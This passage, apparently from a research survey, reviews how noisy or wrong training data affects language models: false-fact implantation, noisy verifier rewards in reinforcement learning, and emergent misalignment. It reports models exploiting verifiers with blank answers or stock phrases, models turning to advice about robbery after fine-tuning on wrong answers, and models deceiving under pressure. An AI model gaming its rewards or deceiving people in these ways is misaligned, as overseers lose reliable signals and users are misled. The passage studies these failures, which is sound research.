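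The scores below 50 per cent are harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the model gave about 43 per cent of the probability to the correct solution, roughly 24 per cent to the error that the pattern predicted, and the remaining third to other errors. It had learned the pattern only partly. The low score may mean that the model had moved towards the false answers, or only that it was less sure of the correct ones. The training texts with random errors also contained different problems from those with predictable errors. There is stronger evidence that correct answers lost their advantage once the models could learn something about which error to expect.

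All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and those with more than a billion parameters saw less than half of their training text. Krestnikov draws no conclusions about commercial models. Model design may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 type scored only 51.2 per cent with random errors.

### An exception and some withdrawn claims

Models did favour correct solutions over one consistent error, a rule that added the same number to the first product in every problem and left the later steps correct. The correct share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one possible wrong solution, nearly the same length as the correct one, so neither splitting nor length explains the result. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, and it remains unclear which other consistent errors would produce the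 same result.

The exception comes from an experiment that was meant to support a broader theory. According to the first version of the paper, models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, since one set of correct rules takes less information to store than many unrelated errors. Models should then be less likely to follow a false rule the more complicated it is. Krestnikov tested this with rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 different offsets. At 86 million parameters, the correct share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when the correct answer was compared only with the single error in the training text, as the theory predicted. It fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent when the comparison included all the errors that the rule could produce. The first result seemed to support the theory only because the models could not predict which offset would be used.

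Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that resistance grows with complexity and that models prefer truth at every size. The latest version of the paper treats compression only as a possible interpretation, although the title still refers to compression. Krestnikov had also claimed that consistent errors score below chance because they are simpler, but the cause turned out to be their slightly shorter solutions.

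Language models may reject some consistent errors more easily when other text exposes them. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false results against other kinds of mathematics, the correct solution won 70.9 per cent of paired comparisons in models with 3.5 million parameters and 60.5 per cent in models with 86 million. Without the checks, it won about half. Krestnikov did not measure the correct share in this test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

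### Networks suited to the error

Whether an error is predictable depends on the network as well as the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, proposed that wrong labels harm a network less if its design suits the correct task, and more if it suits the pattern in the errors.

In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 photograph had an added pink pixel whose position was the correct label. The wrong labels named the object in the photograph, such as a cat or a truck. Convolutional networks are designed to recognise objects, while a multilayer perceptron, which has no special structure for images, learns the position of a pixel from fewer examples.

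| Wrong labels | Perceptron accuracy | Convolutional network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% random | 99.9% | 81.1% |
| 50% naming the object | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% naming the object | 60.2% | 27.0% |

Both networks did worse when the wrong labels followed a pattern. But the convolutional network also did worse than the perceptron with random labels, so much of the gap between them may come from its difficulty with the pixel task. The experiment does not separate that difficulty from its ability to learn the errors.

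Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by connections. The correct answer was the largest value attached to any point, while the wrong labels gave the largest number of connections at any point. When many labels were wrong, all three designs they tested gave poor answers. They then used a small set of correct labels to fit a new final layer to each network's internal features. This reduced the error about tenfold in a design that could not use the connections, and about a thousandfold in one suited to finding the largest value. It barely helped the third design, which was suited to counting connections. A consistent error in the labels can therefore damage a network's internal features, or leave them largely intact and distort only the final answer.

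### False facts in models that already know better

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but a developer who updates an existing model with new text starts from one that has already seen many true statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens to well-known facts in that case by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had one fixed false alternative, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France.

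When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to above 55 per cent when 90 per cent or more were false. Usually, between a quarter and a third of answers were neither the true answer nor the false one. The earlier training probably explains why an even mixture of statements did not produce an even split between true and false answers. Larger models were not more resistant when nearly all the statements were false, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave false answers most often, about 64 per cent of the time.

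A model that has learned a false statement does not necessarily use it in every task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals. In direct comparisons, the models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight candidates. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matching training on true statements.

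Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of answers based on the true and false capitals could lead to a third city, so the result is not evidence that the models had filtered out the false statements. A model that favoured the true capital when asked directly could still choose the false one in the game. With 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice changed to the false capital. Later training on true statements restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them.

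Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced various kinds of legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. After a Qwen3.5 model was trained on text that included 100 passages from such posts, 15 of its 36 accounts of the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The misleading passages made up only 1.76 per cent of the training text, but few other passages covered the fires.

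Whether a language model resists a false claim seems to depend more on how well the claim fits with other knowledge than on its being false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 separately on each of 24 false claims, using 40,000 artificial documents that supported the claim and as many ordinary web pages. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model used the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven. For most claims, telling the model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles changed its answers only slightly.

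Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of how well training would implant it. Most claims were implanted after roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible benefited from more. This is a form of filtering, but it depends on what the model had already learned, so a true discovery that overturned a familiar belief would probably be harder to implant too.

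### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also filter out falsehoods by learning which sources are reliable. This could help with prediction, because a text that contains one false statement may be more likely to contain another. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found some indirect evidence of this in news articles. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can correctly report that an event did not happen, so an event marked this way is not necessarily a false claim.

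They then trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorised the correct facts, and later developed an internal signal that separated true first statements from false ones. This signal improved their predictions on unreliable text by making them less confident in the correct answer to the second statement when the first was false. In this experiment, "true" meant the most frequent answer for a given subject, so a falsehood repeated in most of the training text would count as true.

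There is some evidence that SGD can teach a model to learn more from one source than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about the people. Definitions marked with one random tag agreed with the answers, while those marked with another tag contradicted them.
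2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, marked with the same two tags but without any questions or answers.

After the second stage, the model was better at answering questions about new aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in that stage rewarded it for learning more from that source. The effect was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and weakened with larger mini-batches. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it only on artificial data. In one test, the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one.

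Experiments with more realistic documents give less reason to expect models to weight claims by their apparent credibility. Slocum and colleagues attributed false claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and found no clear difference in how well the model learned them. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the learning on some tests. Signs of credibility mattered less than whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

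Giving a model the web address of each training document makes pretraining more efficient, but this may not be because the model learns which sites are accurate. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that topic labels worked about as well as addresses, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from grouping similar documents.

Trained models respond to the apparent authority of sources in a prompt, but not very reliably. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that 13 open models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley found that models could detect invented statistics when examining them separately, but gave them as much weight as valid ones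 when combining several sources. A source's analytical style affected its influence, but impossible numbers did not reduce it.

Even a model that weighed sources well during training would have to judge most of them by how well they agree with other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that sources that repeat widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could then make one another look reliable.

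## Does reinforcement learning tolerate wrong rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers instead of learning to reproduce supplied ones, as it does in supervised training, and a score determines which of its answers become more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score often comes from a program called a verifier. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs its code on a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out, a wrong entry in the answer key can influence training only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

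Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes and their effects. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

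### When the verifier errs at random

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability u, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability v, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that these probabilities do not depend on anything else about the answer. A correct answer then earns 1 − v on average and a wrong one earns u. If r is the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

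expected reward = u + (1 − u − v) × r

With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, 1 − u − v, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Every answer receives the constant u, so it favours none of them. Training therefore makes correct answers more likely as long as u + v is below 1. At 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average, and above 1, wrong answers earn more. The factor 1 − u − v plays the same role as 1 − 2w did for randomly flipped labels in two classes.

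### What group normalisation changes

Much of the research on RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and the training program converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the constant u. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after division by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is (1 − u − v)/σ. When nearly all answers to a question are wrong, a perfect verifier's rewards have little spread, so the division greatly magnifies the few successes. Random errors add spread and so reduce this magnification. The table applies the formula to large groups of answers.

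| Share of answers that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with u = 0.1, v = 0.2 | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.7 | 17% |

The signal shrinks to 0.7 of its size only on questions the model gets right about half the time. It shrinks much more on questions the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

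Normalisation can also turn a single verifier error into a large update. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, a perfect verifier gives each of them 0, and the model does not change. With u = 0.1, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one wrong answer earns a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is about 2.6. These updates cancel over many questions, because every kind of wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded, but they make training noisier.

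### Slower learning or worse results?

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors change only the speed of learning as long as u + v is below 1. In their model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers then eventually falls to zero, although false negatives slow the last stage. In that stage, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth multiplies the total number of steps by about three with a perfect verifier and by ten with false negatives.

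An experiment tested the theory by adding random errors to the rewards given to Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as it trained on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| u (false positives) | v (false negatives) | 1 − u − v | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
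| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when the factor was positive, barely changed at zero and failed almost completely just below zero. At 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the gap predicts this for a model that is usually wrong. If an eighth of its answers are correct, the gap is 2.3 times as large with the false negatives as with the false positives.

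Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the noisy runs might have caught up if it had continued. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics. Generating more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap, even with much more computation.

The theory has an exception for training with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Such training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Random errors weaken the push, so the model settles closer to its starting point, which also lowers its final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments with such a penalty, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model, although an unusual training setup may explain part of the loss.

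### Errors that training seeks out

The derivation treats each verdict as an independent random draw, but a program that checks the same answer twice gives the same verdict. Suppose a verifier always accepts a blank answer. Before training, the model gets 60 per cent of questions right, answers 39 per cent wrongly and leaves 1 per cent blank. The measured false-positive rate is then 1 in 40, so the formula predicts almost no harm. But the model earns an average reward of 0.61, and it could earn 1 by leaving every answer blank. Each rewarded blank makes further blanks more likely, which raises the false-positive rate.

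*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors on arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6 per cent accuracy when trained with an accurate verifier. With a verifier that also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When the trigger was instead opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The harm depended on how much reward the trigger earned compared with ordinary answers, and on how often the model used it before training. A trigger that the verifier accepted only half the time earned too little reward for the model to adopt it.

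Consistent false negatives had effects similar to those of random noise. A model gets no reward when a verifier rejects a correct answer, but it can sometimes learn to avoid the rejection. For example, when a verifier rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Some language models used as judges approve answers that contain only a stock opening phrase. In one training run with such a judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". But a consistent false positive is not always exploitable. In another experiment, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward but did not reduce the model's accuracy on new problems, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

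Training can also go wrong when the model generates the answers it is graded against, for example by treating its most common answer to each question as correct. At first, the rewards can be much more accurate than those answers. In one case described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Where the majority answer was wrong, most of the model's other answers were also wrong but differed from it, so they correctly received no reward. This protection disappears as the model's answers become more alike. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose briefly and then fell rapidly as the model reinforced its own mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong majority answers.

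### Gains from noisy and meaningless rewards

Several studies in 2025 suggested that RLVR tolerates far worse rewards than these failures imply. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a share of randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers to them earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 75.9 per cent. It still reached 72.0 per cent with 40 per cent of questions reversed, but training collapsed when the share was 50 per cent.

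The averaging argument explains why the model could learn at all. At 40 per cent, u and v are both 0.4, so the factor is 0.2, and 60 questions push the model towards correct answers for every 40 that push it away. The score also levelled off within 150 steps with batches of 128, which is less than one pass through the 57,000 problems. The model could therefore reach that score without repeating questions, and had little chance to memorise particular errors.

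Averaging does not explain why the noisy run did almost as well as the clean one so quickly. Lv and colleagues suspected that the model already had the knowledge to solve most of the problems and that training only had to get it to reason in a suitable way. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the use of 40 words and phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". The score peaked at 70.2 per cent, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 per cent of questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

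Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Spurious Rewards*, using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They used GRPO for 300 steps to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer before training | 27.1 |
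| A majority answer marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, if a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Most other models did not show these gains. Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with the meaningless rewards, and some became worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data. The alternative rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

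### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disputed the result for wrong answers. They examined by hand 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the dataset that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

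To remove such cases, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem. They compared the "wrong" answers with this list, first with a checking program and then with GPT-5 as a judge. They refined the judge's instructions until a sample of 100 decisions contained no errors. The procedure removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again.

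- With only wrong answers in the key, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model trained to put any answer in a box.
- The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent, averaged over the benchmarks.
- With a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the answer to every problem, the model ended up between 6.7 and 27.8 points below its untrained state. Unlike a coin toss, this reward consistently favours whole numbers over fractions and formulas.

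The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high when it was rewarded for these answers as when it was rewarded for correct ones. After training on the wrong answers, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both were allowed several attempts per problem.

Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. They sampled 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62 per cent contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on corrected ones.

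Their results refute the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as correct ones, but they don't refute everything in the 2025 studies. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the model trained on "wrong" answers finished 5 points behind the one trained on correct answers. Some answers in the wrong key were actually correct. With those removed, the gap was 9 points, so they may account for about 4 points, although the training settings differed somewhat. Even with a completely wrong key, the model did better at its first attempt than before training. The coin-toss result and the random reversals by Lv and colleagues do not depend on an answer key. Zhu and Kang object to the reversals on other grounds, arguing that a rule-based verifier does not err at random.

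In February 2026, a month before Zhu and Kang's paper appeared, Shao and colleagues moderated their conclusions by adding to their abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability. The revision was therefore not a response to Zhu and Kang's criticism of Shao and colleagues' data.

### Why a coin toss can raise a score

By the averaging argument, random rewards should have no effect, so the gains must come from something else. Shao and colleagues attribute them to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65 per cent of its solutions before training, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were correct more often, and training with random rewards raised the share containing code to over 90 per cent. Without any training, making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python"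 raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

Shao and colleagues attribute this shift to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training can change a token's probability before the model generates new answers. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit restrains it. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others.

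*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to test problems in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word, or nearly so, for 54.6 per cent of the problems. Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random and wrong rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

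*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found gains in settings that Chen et al. consider free of such contamination. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform, but found that this alone does not improve accuracy. The most recent study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), gave two versions of the same OLMo model identical answers and identical random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. Training on strings of random tokens also had sharply different effects depending on whether a prompt to solve a mathematics problem came before them.

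Part of the apparent gain may come from low starting scores. If a model scores low at first because of an unsuitable prompt, training can raise its score just by teaching it the expected format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies.

### How the two sides fit together

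Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, which resolves much of the conflict between these results. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so the errors had no pattern a model could learn. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers followed the model's own tendencies, and the errors in BIRD were real mistakes. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors like those in the other two cases gradually reduce accuracy. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are the most dangerous because they can lead to collapse even when they are rare.

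The effect of random errors also depends on how they combine with group normalisation. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing all the rewards in up to 15 per cent of groups made little difference, but reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because many groups contain only correct or only wrong answers. Reversing every reward in such a group leaves them all equal, so the group still doesn't change the model. Reversing one reward makes that answer stand out, and normalisation gives it a large advantage.

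The evidence for these conclusions is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematical tasks. Results on MATH-500 are particularly hard to interpret if Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the problems.

### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose what they call a backward correction, which makes the expected reward equal to the true one. Solving the earlier formula for r gives

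corrected reward = (observed reward − u) / (1 − u − v)

With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, an observed reward of 1 becomes about 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes about −0.14. A correct answer passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0.

The correction needs reliable values for u and v, and their sum must be below 1. As the sum approaches 1, the corrected rewards become extreme. With u = v = 0.4, they are 3 and −2, which makes individual updates very noisy. The developer must also apply the correction after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. If every question has the same error rates, the correction on average only makes the steps larger, much as a higher learning rate would. It can do more when the rates differ between kinds of question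 and the developer knows how they differ.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which requires only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent when the verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, but with real verifiers the gains from both corrections were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach and also models the errors as random flips.

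All these methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer key violates this assumption because it always rejects the correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. The backward formula would then give the correct answer a reward of −0.14 and the wrong one 1.29, which widens the gap in favor of the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on such data, giving it the true noise rate, but the only remedy that worked was correcting the key. With half the answers wrong, neither the forward correction nor four other variants of GRPO consistently improved on the ordinary version, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

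## How much wrong data changes a model's wider conduct

Training a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems mostly makes it worse at mathematics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that wrong examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When users then asked about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly, the model sometimes suggested violence. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Clarke and colleagues strengthened it by adding clean examples.

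Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with the view that errors in training data average out. If they did, a model trained on car-repair advice that was wrong a tenth of the time should give slightly worse car-repair advice and otherwise behave the same.

### From wrong car advice to bank robbery

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

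Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader treated as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it also became misaligned on other subjects. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewards only had to strengthen an internal representation of bad conduct that the model already had.

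### One feature that fits every wrong example

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Wang and colleagues propose that the model forms internal features for such characters, which they call personas. Strengthening one of these features makes all the wrong answers in a fine-tuning set more probable at once. The gradients from two pieces of bad car advice differ in their details, but both strengthen the persona. Averaging the gradients cancels the differing details and keeps this shared effect.

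In a small illustrative model, the badness of an answer on subject k is s + t(k), where s affects every subject and t(k) affects only subject k. The target is 1 for wrong examples and 0 for correct ones. All parameters start at zero, and plain gradient descent on squared error runs until the model fits the data. The badness of answers on a subject that was not in the training set is then s.

| Subjects with wrong examples | Subjects with correct examples | Badness on a new subject |
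|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.1 |

When the wrong examples cover one subject, the shared term s and the subject-specific term t(k) receive the same gradient, so each accounts for half of the badness. When they cover four subjects, every example pushes s up, but only a quarter of them push up any one t(k). Adding correct examples on other subjects pushes s back down, and training then assigns the badness to the one subject where it occurs.

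Wang and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened these one at a time. The most influential one is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

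Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf located the persona by comparing the model's internal states when the same answers were attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Blocking the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the test does not show that these directions affect only wider conduct. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased broad misalignment, in line with the second row of the table.

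Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model acquires a general evil persona. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

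They also found that the internal direction behind misalignment depends on the training data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing from the same model the direction found in one trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. These results would fit several overlapping features, each covering related kinds of data, better than a single persona. Wang and colleagues' own findings also suggest this, since different features produced different kinds of bad conduct.

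### The share at which misalignment appears

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in the same subject, keeping the total at 6,000 answers. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in programming it appeared only when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5 per cent wrong answers, when the models still passed every test of their conduct.

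In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on similar mixtures. Their tables do not support their conclusion that 10 per cent wrong data causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. The next table gives their results for finance. The harmful answers are out of about 100 finance questions, and the "evil" answers are to questions on other subjects.

| Share of wrong training answers | Harmful finance answers, obvious errors | "Evil" answers, obvious errors | "Evil" answers, subtle errors |
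|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 51 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 72 | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The number of finance answers that the grader rated excellent did fall sharply, from 89 for the original GPT-4o to 16 after fine-tuning with 10 per cent obvious errors. The grader still rated nearly all the others good. The number of excellent answers was about the same with 25 or 50 per cent errors, so the errors probably did not cause the drop. The style of the training answers may have caused it, but Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone, which would have shown whether the drop occurs without errors.

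The lowest reported threshold at which wrong data changes a model's wider conduct is 1 per cent. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical answers to ordinary instruction data and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. When wrong answers made up 1 per cent of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by a quarter and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8 per cent.

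On a separate test of deception, the reported threshold was 2 per cent for Qwen and about 30 per cent for Llama. The evidence for both figures is weak. The Qwen model deceived in 41 of 180 scenarios, compared with 34 after training on the ordinary data alone. The Llama model deceived more often with 30 per cent wrong data than with 50 per cent, which suggests that chance played a large part.

### Why the thresholds differ

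The effect of wrong examples depends partly on what else the model trains on. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45 per cent of its answers to general questions were then misaligned. Training only on a random 5 per cent of the advice, or 295 examples, had about the same effect. Wang and colleagues' health mixture, at 25 per cent wrong, contained 1,500 wrong answers and 4,500 correct ones. The models and graders differ, but the comparison suggests that correct answers to the same kind of question reduce the effect of wrong ones, as averaging predicts.

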